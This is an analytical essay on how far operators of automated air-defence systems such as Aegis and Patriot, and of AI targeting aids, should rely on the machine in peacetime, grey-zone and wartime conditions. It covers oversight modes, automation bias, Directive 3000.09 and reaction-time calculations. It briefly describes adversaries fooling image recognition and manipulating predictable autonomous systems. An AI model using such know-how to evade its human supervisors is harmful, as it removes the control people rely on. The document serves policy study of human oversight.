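# Operator trust in human and machine judgement in peace and war

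## Operators, automated weapons and the problem of two settings

Since the 1980s the United States has fielded air-defence weapons that can detect an aircraft or missile, classify it as hostile and shoot it down without a person touching the controls. Two have long public records: Aegis, which the Navy carries on warships, and Patriot, which the Army uses to defend ground forces and important sites. Newer software, much of which uses machine learning, recommends targets and leaves the firing to people. An armed force must decide how far operators should rely on each of these systems. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the weapon or targeting system, including the commander who approves its use. Forces write their decision into doctrine, their official guidance on how units should use their weapons, and drill crews to follow it.

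The same crew may have to use the same machine in both peacetime and combat. In peacetime, nearly everything on the radar is harmless, and commanders mostly teach operators to put human judgement first. But in combat, those operators may survive only if they let the machine act.

In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, illustrates the problem with an invented scene. The destroyer USS Nitze is sailing within 12 nautical miles of Fiery Cross Reef, a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea, to assert freedom of navigation. Its Aegis system could fire by itself, but the captain has set it to wait for an operator's permission, as on any peacetime patrol. Then anti-ship missiles appear, flying at three times the speed of sound, and by the time the call to battle stations goes out the crew has less than five seconds. The ship launches interceptors, but they are still climbing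 when the missiles hit.

Montgomery wrote the scene to argue for more reliance on the machine, and a fictional ship is not evidence of how a real crew would fare. But the captain's choice was sensible given what the captain knew. An accidental launch beside that reef could look to China like an attack, and the arrangement that protects against such an accident is also why the ship loses its five seconds.

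### Who fires, and who can stop it

Under operator approval, usually called "human in the loop", the machine must wait for a person's approval before firing. Under operator supervision ("human on the loop"), the machine fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, the machine carries out the whole task, from sensing to firing, without human intervention.

Official American definitions differ slightly. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which Montgomery cites, classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after activation, even if an operator is standing by to override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. The directive also requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".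 Montgomery fairly complains that nobody has defined "appropriate", and most of the dispute about doctrine is about that word.

It helps to think of approval and supervision as settings and not as kinds of weapon. Aegis and Patriot can each run either way.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is an operator's expectation that a person or machine will perform as needed when the operator is affected by the result. Reliance is how the operator then acts, whether by accepting the machine's output, checking it or overriding it. Patriot operators trust the system if they expect it to label aircraft correctly, and rely on it if they press the engage switch without looking at the evidence behind the label.

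Trusting a machine and relying on it usually go together, but not always. An operator with serious doubts may still fire on the machine's label because there is no time to do anything else. Another may praise the system in a questionnaire but keep checking every track by hand. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, treat trust as an attitude shaped by a person's disposition, the situation and past experience with machines. Researchers try to measure it with surveys, behaviour such as taking a system's advice, or recordings of brain activity and facial expression. Surveying soldiers about their trust in a machine may therefore measure something different from observing how they use it.

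Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the current conditions. For example, a ship's crew might accept the radar's classifications in the open ocean but check them closely near a cluttered coast, where radars are more likely to show false contacts and miss real ones.

Trust above that level leads to automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its performance warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into two errors. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a watch officer overlooks an incoming missile. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when a crew fires at a friendly jet that the screen shows as an enemy missile.

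Konaev and colleagues describe an experiment that tested for both errors in 25 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed 55 percent of the faults that the automation failed to flag, such as a wrongly loaded altitude clearance. When a false alert warned of an engine fire, all 25 shut the engine down, although the other engine readings were normal. The more experienced pilots were less likely to notice the automation's failures. The sample is small, and the shutdowns are not clear evidence of too much trust in the automation, because a pilot can reasonably judge that ignoring a real fire is worse than shutting down a working engine. An air-defence operator has to make a similar judgement about which mistake is worse, with other people's aircraft at risk.

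Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is at least as good as the alternative. An example is an officer who sees one false alarm early in a watch and then discounts every sound warning after it. According to Konaev and colleagues, people prefer human forecasts even in prediction tasks where algorithms generally do better, and they lose confidence quickly when a machine errs early on. But an officer is right to overrule a machine that is unreliable in the conditions at hand. Judging whether a given crew is biased, averse or well calibrated therefore requires the machine's error rate, which armed forces seldom publish.

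### How Aegis gets from a contact to a shot

Aegis is built around a radar that can search for targets, track more than 100 of them and guide missiles, all at the same time. When the radar picks up a contact, the system opens a track, a running record of that object, and classifies it. Montgomery lists the characteristics it uses as category (air, surface or subsurface), geometry (range, bearing and altitude), motion (speed, course, whether it is closing and how near it will pass), identity, and reply to IFF (identification friend or foe). IFF is a radio query and reply that crews use to tell their own and civilian aircraft from hostile ones. If the characteristics point to a threat, the system computes a firing solution, selects a weapon and can then launch it.

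How Aegis treats each radar contact depends on doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that the crew types in at a console, not written guidance as the name suggests. A simplified statement might label an air contact hostile if it is inside a certain range, is closing above a certain speed and has given no friendly IFF reply. Before a deployment, the crew collects the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet and writes both general and threat-specific statements, which it should revise when the ship moves to another region. A good deal of human judgement therefore goes into Aegis weeks before any contact appears, and anyone who later relies on the system is partly relying on colleagues' guesses about what an attack would look like.

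Crews can switch on each family of doctrine statements separately. One family sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third, Drop-Track, clears false tracks, such as those caused by weather, from the display. Auto-SM, named after the Navy's Standard Missile, picks out threatening targets and notifies the operators, who fire by hand. Auto-Special fires at any threat that meets its conditions unless someone stops it.

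The Fire Inhibit Switch is a keyed, analogue hardware switch that enables or disables the ship's vertical missile launchers. With the key at "off", as it is for the patrol in the Nitze scene, no doctrine statement can launch a missile. The Navy uses the switch, together with the way crews write their doctrine statements, to keep Aegis at operator approval, although the system is capable of operator supervision.

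Combat-systems operators gave Montgomery two reasons for this. They said the decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer, whatever the equipment can do. They also doubted that Aegis performs well enough to fire by itself, partly because few people fully understand how large numbers of doctrine statements interact, and partly because any radar makes mistakes in turbulent air and near land. Outsiders cannot tell whether this doubt is well calibrated or algorithm aversion, because the radar's detection error rate is classified.

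### How Patriot does it

Patriot, a land-based system, works in much the same way, and more of its logic is public. The Department of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual from the years when aircraft were the main concern, describes it in detail. Patriot has since received new missiles and software, so the manual is best read as a guide to the original design.

The radar searches its assigned sector. Once it has a stable track, the battery reports the track to its battalion, where a computer compares it with tracks from other batteries to see whether they belong to the same object. In automatic mode, the system then identifies the aircraft using a points score. An aircraft gains points for friendly behaviour, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and loses them for suspicious behaviour, such as entering prohibited airspace. It can also lose points for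 jamming. Every few seconds the computer adds up the score and labels the aircraft a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. A valid reply to the secure form of IFF query makes it a "true friend" regardless of the score. Operators can overrule most of the machine's labels.

The crew cannot alter the individual point values, which are in a classified companion to the manual, but it can choose among three complete sets of them, one for peacetime, one for increased alert or transition, and one for war. The same aircraft flying the same path could therefore be classified as unknown under one set and hostile under another. Patriot's designers had clearly seen the problem of two settings, and they built part of their answer into the identification software.

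The weapons control status determines whether Patriot may fire at what it has identified. Higher headquarters sets this status for whole areas or for particular blocks of airspace. Under "weapons free", the system can automatically engage hostiles and unknowns. Under "weapons tight", the default, it can automatically engage only hostiles. Under "weapons hold", it engages nothing automatically, though an operator can still fire at a hostile manually.

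Eligible targets go into a queue, most threatening first. In the semi-automatic mode an operator engages each one by hand, mostly in queue order. In the automatic mode the system works through the queue itself. Two people sit at the battery's consoles, one to start and monitor engagements and the other to make sure that no missile goes to a friendly aircraft. After the launch command, according to the Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the computer steers the missile towards the target until the missile's own seeker picks it up. The operators can still stop an engagement by shutting off the radar's transmissions. This destroys any missile the battery has in flight, but the battery also loses all its tracks, so few crews under attack would do it lightly.

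The two systems' settings line up closely, as Kahn and colleagues show:

| What the machine does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects and tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification | Judges each track and gives it an identity |
| Also identifies | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrine | Automatic identification mode | Watches the labels and corrects them |
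| Also picks out threatening targets | Auto-SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Approves and fires each shot |
| Also fires | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Watches and can halt the engagement |

The term "human in the loop" covers a wide range of operator approval. An operator who personally identifies a track and then fires is approving their own judgement, while an operator in the third row is approving a target that the machine has already labelled and ranked, perhaps with seconds to look at it.

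The two services formed opposite habits with these similar machines. Kahn and colleagues describe a Navy bias towards the human, with several qualified sailors helping to identify a single track, and an Army bias towards the system. Army guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. As early as 1987 the Department of the Army preferred automatic identification to manual, judging it faster, more reliable and more consistent, provided that crews set the criteria properly. The Army was assessing its own new weapon, sixteen years before Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Montgomery attributes the contrast partly to the systems' different jobs. A Patriot battery in Iraq was guarding a limited area against a known type of threat, while an Aegis ship has to watch in every direction for many types, and one mistaken launch could set off an international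 crisis.

### What changes between peace and war

When war begins, the machine and its crew may stay the same, but their circumstances change, starting with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and against whom the crew may use force. In peacetime, these rules usually limit the crew to self-defence, so before firing it must be satisfied that a contact is attacking or about to attack. In war, the rules may allow the crew to fire at anything it has positively identified as the enemy's.

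War also changes the traffic on radar. In peacetime, almost all contacts are airliners, merchant ships and the patrols of other states. War clears away much of the civilian traffic and adds real attackers, though it can also fill the sky with friendly aircraft. The share of contacts that are hostile (the base rate) affects how much a crew should trust an alarm. Crews also have less time to check a contact in war. A peacetime crew can often call an aircraft by radio, send someone to look at it or ask a superior, but a crew facing supersonic missiles may have time for none of these.

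The consequences of each kind of mistake also differ between peace and war. Shooting wrongly in peacetime kills people who were no threat, as the cruiser USS Vincennes did when it destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and it may start a war. Failing to shoot does no harm on nearly every peacetime day, because there is no attack. In war, a wrong shot is still a disaster for the people in the aircraft, but failing to shoot is far more likely than in peacetime to get the ship sunk.

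In war the operators are also in danger, which they rarely are in peacetime, and the stress can affect their judgement. According to research that Konaev and colleagues review, people who are under high stress or doing several things at once tend to trust a machine's recommendations too much, even when other signs point against them. If that holds for air-defence crews, those trained to doubt the machine may start deferring to it when the fighting begins.

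These five conditions do not change together in the grey zone, which is hostile activity between states that is neither ordinary peace nor open war. In 2016, when the destroyer USS William P. Lawrence passed within 12 nautical miles of Fiery Cross Reef, three Chinese warships and two fighter jets responded, but nobody fired. Montgomery recalls transits of the Strait of Hormuz on the bridge of an aircraft carrier while Iranian speedboats ran threatening courses towards it, under a policy the Navy called "disciplined restraint". Crews in such waters have peacetime rules and peacetime penalties for a wrong shot, but the weapons around them could leave them as little time to decide as they would have in war. They must protect civilians as the law of armed conflict requires, and they have a right to defend themselves, but they may not manage both when they have only a few seconds to judge an ambiguous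 contact.

### Software that only recommends

Many newer military AI systems cannot fire weapons. Decision-support systems, for example, recommend targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. In Squad X, an American research programme, robots on the ground and in the air scout ahead of an infantry squad, and AI condenses what they find and sends it to the soldiers' handheld devices. The soldiers then decide whether to act on it.

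A weapon under operator supervision fires if the operator does nothing, while a recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it. Operators who trust the weapon too much fail to step in, and those who trust the software too much accept its recommendations too easily. Too little trust also does harm, when a crew switches off a defence it needs or a squad ignores a true warning. Konaev and colleagues point out that operators who do not trust a system will be reluctant to follow its recommendations, and so will not benefit from its speed and precision.

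Some automated weapons also work as decision-support systems in certain settings. Aegis under Auto-SM and Patriot in semi-automatic mode pick out targets, then wait for a person before firing. Evidence about one kind of system can therefore apply to the other, within limits. Aegis follows if-then rules that its crew wrote, so a patient officer could in principle trace why it labelled a track hostile. Users often can't do this with software that has learned from data, and most of the trust research that Konaev and colleagues found in 2021 concerned older, rule-based systems.

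There are three main proposals for a single doctrine that covers both peace and war. Some would have a person decide before every shot in either setting, and would accept the delay to keep human control. Others would rely on the machine whenever a few seconds could change the outcome, and would train crews in peacetime to let it act. A third group would give the machine more freedom to fire as an attack becomes more likely, and less as the danger passes.

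## The case for a human decision before firing, in peace and in war

The strictest of these proposals would require an operator's approval before weapons such as Aegis and Patriot fire, whatever the threat. Its supporters first ask who is accountable for the shot.

Under the law of war, commanders are responsible for what their forces do. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, require them to prevent and punish breaches by their subordinates, and make them liable if they had reason to know of a breach and took no feasible step to stop it. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts command responsibility as customary law. These rules presuppose subordinates who can understand an order and whom a court can punish, and a court cannot punish a machine. If Aegis picks the target and fires, the captain is still responsible, but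 no person decided to fire at that target.

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes how this responsibility can weigh on an officer even when a person makes the decision. At 02:47 a coalition partner's AI system recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, have spent sixteen hours building the case. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's, puts one question to the partner's staff, and approves. The strike goes well, and the commander thinks about it for six months. The commander is accountable for that approval under Australian law, although published Australian doctrine contains no procedure for making it.

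A court could also hold a captain responsible for switching on Auto-Special, so responsibility alone does not prove that the decision must come just before the shot. But the decision to switch it on covers a class of contacts, and the longer the gap before the shot, the less the captain knows about what the missile will hit. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, in the law journal Just Security, gives an example from land warfare. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks nearby and breaks the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. There would be much less doubt about responsibility if a person had approved each tank as a target.

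People may also know things that the sensors cannot register. A watch officer may have heard that an airliner left late, or that an ally is holding an exercise. Software trained on data can do especially badly in unfamiliar surroundings. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an American advocacy group) cites Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects of interest in drone and satellite imagery. Its vision component had been trained on scenes from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until its developers added pictures of Ukraine. An enemy can also cause such failures on purpose. Researchers have made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking tape on it, which would fool few human drivers.

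This argument is stronger for strikes on the ground than for air defence. An operator at an Aegis console mostly sees data the radar has already processed, so if the radar's altitude reading is wrong, the operator will probably get the altitude wrong too. Human judgement helps when the person has a separate source to check against and time to check it.

A force that requires human approval in peacetime and drops it in war needs somebody to recognise that war has begun. This is hardest in the first hour, when civilian aircraft are still flying, reports conflict, and one mistaken shot can turn an incident into a war. A crew that has spent years checking tracks before firing would have to abandon the habit just when a mistake could do most harm. The research that Konaev and colleagues review also suggests that stress makes people defer to machines. If so, a firm rule requiring approval at least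 works against that tendency. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, likewise recommended more operator control of Patriot after the friendly-fire losses of 2003.

Anyone who holds this view has to accept that a ship like Montgomery's Nitze will sometimes be hit while its crew is deciding. The rule is meant to prevent worse things, such as destroyed airliners and accidental wars. Without public error rates for the machines, outsiders cannot say whether the benefit is worth the risk.

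### Trusting a machine's behaviour and trusting its reasons

Reliability is only one basis for trust, and *Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) argues that it is the wrong one for highly autonomous weapons. A machine's high reliability therefore does not necessarily weaken the case for requiring human approval before it fires. *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks's slides for a talk on the same subject, contrasts "thin" trust with "thick" trust.

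Thin trust means knowing what a person or machine will do, based on predictable behaviour in familiar conditions. Soldiers need only this kind of trust in a rifle or a truck. Thick trust means knowing why someone acts, which requires some understanding of their values, beliefs and dispositions. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover every situation they will meet. A soldier who knows that a comrade is careful about civilians can guess what that comrade will do on a street unfamiliar to both.

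Roff and Danks consider weapons that would select their own targets, adapt to changes around them and plan beyond the immediate task, which they thought would probably arrive in the near future. Such a weapon may do something new even in a familiar setting, so thin trust fails. Thick trust is also hard to build, because the machine has no human beliefs or desires, and the words people use to explain one another may not fit it, particularly if it learns. They conclude that more autonomy in such weapons leads to less trust.

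Roff and Danks suggest three ways to address the problem, all of which may be necessary. A soldier could specialise in handling one machine, much as a dog handler does. The whole unit could train with it from boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The armed forces could also change how they develop and buy such weapons so that everyone understands them. None of these measures requires a person to approve each shot, so the argument supports caution about autonomy in general more than it supports operator approval in particular.

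It also applies only in part to Aegis, whose if-then rules are well suited to thin trust. But thin trust holds only in known conditions. A crew that has watched Aegis classify airliners and fishing boats for six months knows how it behaves in peacetime, but may never have seen it face a mass missile attack. The Navy could narrow that gap with realistic tests, but would then face another problem. ARI cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's point that an enemy who can predict an autonomous system can manipulate it, so the regularity that lets a crew trust Aegis could also help an attacker plan around it.

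### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American officials often describe their policy as if it already required operator approval. In 2026 a Pentagon official told the news outlet NOTUS that the department's policies include "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited Directive 3000.09 (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive contains no such requirement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the original version does not ban autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "human in the loop". The later version does not contain the phrase either.

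That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase Montgomery criticised as undefined. The phrase is deliberately vague; according to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment.

The directive sets more concrete duties around this phrase. The armed forces must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for more input. Its controls must show which actions the machine will perform and which are left to the operator, and must provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise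 judgement, and must keep doctrine under review so that crews understand the machine's limits. None of these duties sets a minimum time for a decision or requires a person to approve each shot. The glossary adds that minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

Autonomous weapons also need a special review by senior officials. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve each weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

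Several categories of weapon are exempt from this review, and one of them covers most of what Aegis and Patriot do in automatic mode. This category is operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time to respond or come in numbers meant to overwhelm the defence. The weapons may target only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. An aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a pilot inside, so the limit would not protect a friendly jet that the machine had mislabelled. The general duty to allow for human judgement still applies, but the Pentagon evidently thinks that supervision can satisfy it. American policy therefore permits automatic fire in a situation where the strict view would forbid it.

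The rules have changed less since 2012 than the rewriting suggests. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was 15 pages long, and its 2023 successor is 24. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, the additions include ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

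Outsiders have few ways to tell how the directive works in practice. In 2023 the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers. Congress has since required the Pentagon by law to report and explain each waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

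A third version of the directive is due. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest available. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A system under operator supervision could meet that definition. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators. However, the memorandum's clause on commanders concerns civil liberties and privacy, not who decides to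 fire.

Congress may settle some of this. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) describes a draft defence bill from June that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define part of what it means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference with a law making people central to decisions about force.

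### Government positions on human control

Governments find it easier to agree that people should stay in control than to agree on what this requires of a weapon's crew. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, according to The Cove. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" in its military policy, and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in its principles. A government could accept any of these and still let a supervised weapon fire by itself.

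Australia did not join the 42 states. The Cove describes Australia's stance as permissive and in line with that of the United States and Britain, with which Australia has sponsored working papers on the subject.

Governments are more definite about human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them, and the Senate committee's draft bill would bar the American military from leaving a nuclear launch decision to AI, as Liang reports. Neither limit applies to an interceptor with a conventional warhead.

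The United Nations has held talks on common rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 it set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and government experts were still discussing a draft text in 2025. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. The United States and Russia have also resisted binding rules.

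### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection to the strict view is that an operator who has only a few seconds and a machine that is usually right will tend to press the button. The rule then delays firing without adding judgement. This tendency also undermines the argument from responsibility, because the operator takes the blame for a choice they had no real chance to make. ARI identifies this danger wherever people oversee fast machines, and cites research in which people checked a machine's advice less as time ran short.

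In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission demanded it, provided Congress was told, and the rule would not apply to defensive systems that must respond faster. ARI reasoned that people need about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven.

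Those figures are a weak basis. They come partly from a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars take in the road around them, which is easier than working out whether a radar track is an airliner. ARI itself argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot losses of 2003, an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it. By that standard, five seconds is too short. ARI calls five seconds a bare minimum, and accepts that operators would also need training, better displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

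Longer reviews can also be superficial. The Cove recounts press reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza approved targets recommended by an AI system called Lavender after about twenty seconds each, and treated its output as equal to human analysis. The Israeli military says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and has called the published figures baseless. If the reports are right, those reviewers had about four times ARI's minimum, and the extra time did little to improve their scrutiny.

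How the person uses the time probably matters more than how long it is, so the procedures that The Cove suggests are more promising. The operator would read out the recommendation, the machine's confidence, the model and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one aloud. Strikes likely to harm more civilians would need a second officer's approval. A legal officer would ask, among other things, whether evidence from outside the AI shows that the target is lawful. These steps could fit into ninety seconds, but hardly into five. The article offers them as drafts for units to try and gives no results from trials.

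A required review is therefore reasonable for planned strikes and for software that recommends ground targets, if it is long enough and includes a check against separate evidence. This does not support the strict view for missile defence. The Nitze had less than five seconds, so ARI's minimum review time would have guaranteed the hit, and ARI avoids that result only by exempting such systems. Requiring a person's approval before every interceptor launch would be stricter than both ARI's proposal and the Pentagon's directive. Under either of those, the captain makes the real decision earlier, when choosing whether to turn the key and let Aegis fire.

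## The case for relying on the machine when seconds decide

In the Nitze scene, the captain follows standard procedure and loses the ship. Montgomery, who wrote the scene for a thesis at the US Naval War College, blames the procedure. Crews trained in peacetime to put human judgement first carry that habit into the grey zone, where they face the dangers of war and may have only seconds to drop the habit.

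Later fighting gives some support to the point about habits. On 19 October 2023, a routine day aboard the destroyer USS Carney turned into a battle with drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The crew "definitely fell back on their training", one of its officers told the U.S. Navy afterwards. Presumably, a crew trained to wait for permission would also wait for it in battle.

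Montgomery thinks policy-makers wrongly assume that a crew will have time to use its judgement and that its judgement will be better than the machine's. The thesis gives few figures for how much time a crew has, but some can be calculated with simple geometry.

### How many seconds a crew has

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. Many anti-ship missiles exploit this by skimming a few metres above the sea. A ship's radar can first see such a missile at a distance, in kilometres, of about

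d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. With an antenna at 15 metres and a missile at 10 metres, the distance is about 29 km. A missile flying at 1,020 metres per second, or about three times the speed of sound, covers that in 28 seconds. One flying at 306 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 95.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because its interceptor has to fly out and meet the missile. While the crew decides, the missile keeps coming. Once the interceptor launches, the two close the remaining gap at their combined speed. If the missile flies at speed v, the interceptor averages speed u and the crew takes t seconds, they meet at this distance from the ship:

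r = u (d − vt) / (u + v)

Suppose the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and the crew takes ten seconds to fire it. By then the faster missile has flown 10.2 km and is 18.8 km from the ship. The two close at 2,020 metres per second and meet about nine seconds later, 9 km from the ship. If the crew takes 20 seconds, they meet at about 4 km.

| Time taken to decide | Where the ship intercepts a missile at 1,020 m/s | Where it intercepts a missile at 306 m/s |
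|---|---|---|
| None | 14 km | 22 km |
| 10 seconds | 9 km | 20 km |
| 20 seconds | 4 km | 18 km |

Each second of delay brings the interception of the faster missile about 500 metres closer to the ship. This matters because interceptors sometimes miss. If the first one misses at 9 km and the ship launches another at once, the second meets the missile at between 4 and 5 km. A crew that took 20 seconds gets its first chance at about that distance, so the extra ten seconds have lost it a shot. Against the slower missile, a crew that took 20 seconds would still have room for several attempts. The argument from time therefore applies mainly to supersonic missiles.

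The case for relying on the machine is also stronger against several missiles than against one. A crew that spent ARI's proposed minimum of five seconds on each of four missiles in turn would approve the last shot after 20 seconds. It could avoid this delay by approving all four shots together, but then it would hardly be judging each target.

The calculation assumes that the radar detects the missile the instant it clears the horizon, and that missile and interceptor fly straight at each other at constant speed. A real interceptor has to climb, turn and accelerate, and Aegis takes a moment to turn a radar echo into a track, so the crew would have less time than the table shows. A higher antenna, or a warning from an aircraft or another ship, would give them more.

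The weather can matter as much as any of these. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, describes 20 live-fire exercises in which the distance at which the Aegis radar established a track varied by a factor of three to four with conditions. Sometimes the air bends radar waves along the surface, so the ship can detect a sea-skimming missile far beyond the normal horizon. At other times it leaves gaps in which the radar detects nothing. If the radar picked up the supersonic missile at half the calculated distance, a crew that took ten seconds would intercept it only 2 km away.

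Near Fiery Cross Reef, the horizon would hardly limit a crew's warning time. China has put supersonic anti-ship missiles on the reef, and a ship 12 nautical miles (22 km) away would have about 22 seconds from launch to impact, ignoring the time a missile needs to reach full speed. If the crew took 20 seconds to decide, any interception would happen less than 1 km from the ship.

Montgomery's scene is less clear about where the time went. When the call to battle stations goes out, the missiles are about 5 km away, so most of the warning time has already passed. Automatic fire might have saved the ship if the crew spent that time deciding, but it would have helped much less if the radar was slow to find the missiles.

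The Carney's captain, Jeremy Robertson, said that dealing with a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). The horizon calculation does not apply to ballistic missiles, which come down from high altitude, but the crew's decision times fall almost exactly in the table's range. In those seconds the crew had to work out whether the missile was coming towards the ship and within reach, and make sure that nobody was out on deck, where a launch could injure them. A captain who switched Aegis to automatic fire would have to clear the deck beforehand.

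The Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times and returned home, which is evidence that an alert crew can keep up with a fast attack. It is weaker evidence about the attack Montgomery fears. Navy Times reported in early 2024 that most of the Red Sea interceptions involved one or two targets at a time, and an analyst told the paper that it remained to be seen how crews would handle coordinated salvos.

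On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely. The ship destroyed it with its Phalanx, an automated gun for targets at very close range. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* describes the gun as the Navy's "last line of defense". *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that an official would not tell Military Times why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile sooner. The cause could have been a slow decision, late detection or something else, but once the missile was that close, there was almost no time for anyone to deliberate.

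### Whether human judgement is worth waiting for

Montgomery's doubts about human judgement draw on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1974 that people estimate probabilities with mental shortcuts that sometimes mislead them. One shortcut is to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A crew that remembers a recent attack on another ship may therefore be too quick to take an ambiguous contact for a missile. Another shortcut is to keep a first estimate after new evidence should have changed it. Montgomery finds both in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns.

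Montgomery also discusses a decision that involved no automated weapon. In Afghanistan in 2008, a bomb hit an American platoon on patrol, and a helicopter crew saw possible enemy fighters nearby and asked to fire. H. M. Denny, then a lieutenant, had twelve questions that nobody could answer in time and lacked the authority to approve the strike, but approved it anyway. Denny later described the decision as one that a professional had to make. The dead turned out to be insurgents, but the same evidence could have led Denny to kill curious villagers. Montgomery thinks Denny was lucky, and warns against calling a decision right because it turned out well.

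This shows that people can judge badly under pressure, but not that a machine would judge better. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did simple tasks in calm conditions, as Montgomery acknowledges. A bias is also easy to find in a decision once its outcome is known. A crew that overestimates a threat could also write that mistake into its doctrine statements.

### Self-defence and the duty to distinguish civilians

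A ship's crew with ten seconds to judge an ambiguous contact may have to choose between its right to defend itself and its duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. It may lose the ship by waiting or kill the passengers of an airliner by firing.

Montgomery does not fully settle whether crews in the grey zone should trust the machine or people. The shortage of time is a reason to encourage them to trust the machine. But a machine's mistake could start a war, and civilians are hard to pick out, so Montgomery also says the rules of engagement should direct crews to trust people. The thesis therefore supports automatic fire in peacetime less strongly than the Nitze scene suggests.

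Montgomery proposes giving the machine more of the work before the shot. American targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. AI could help with the first four, so that the person or machine deciding whether to engage has a better identification to rely on. This would help both the crew and the airliner, provided the identification really is better.

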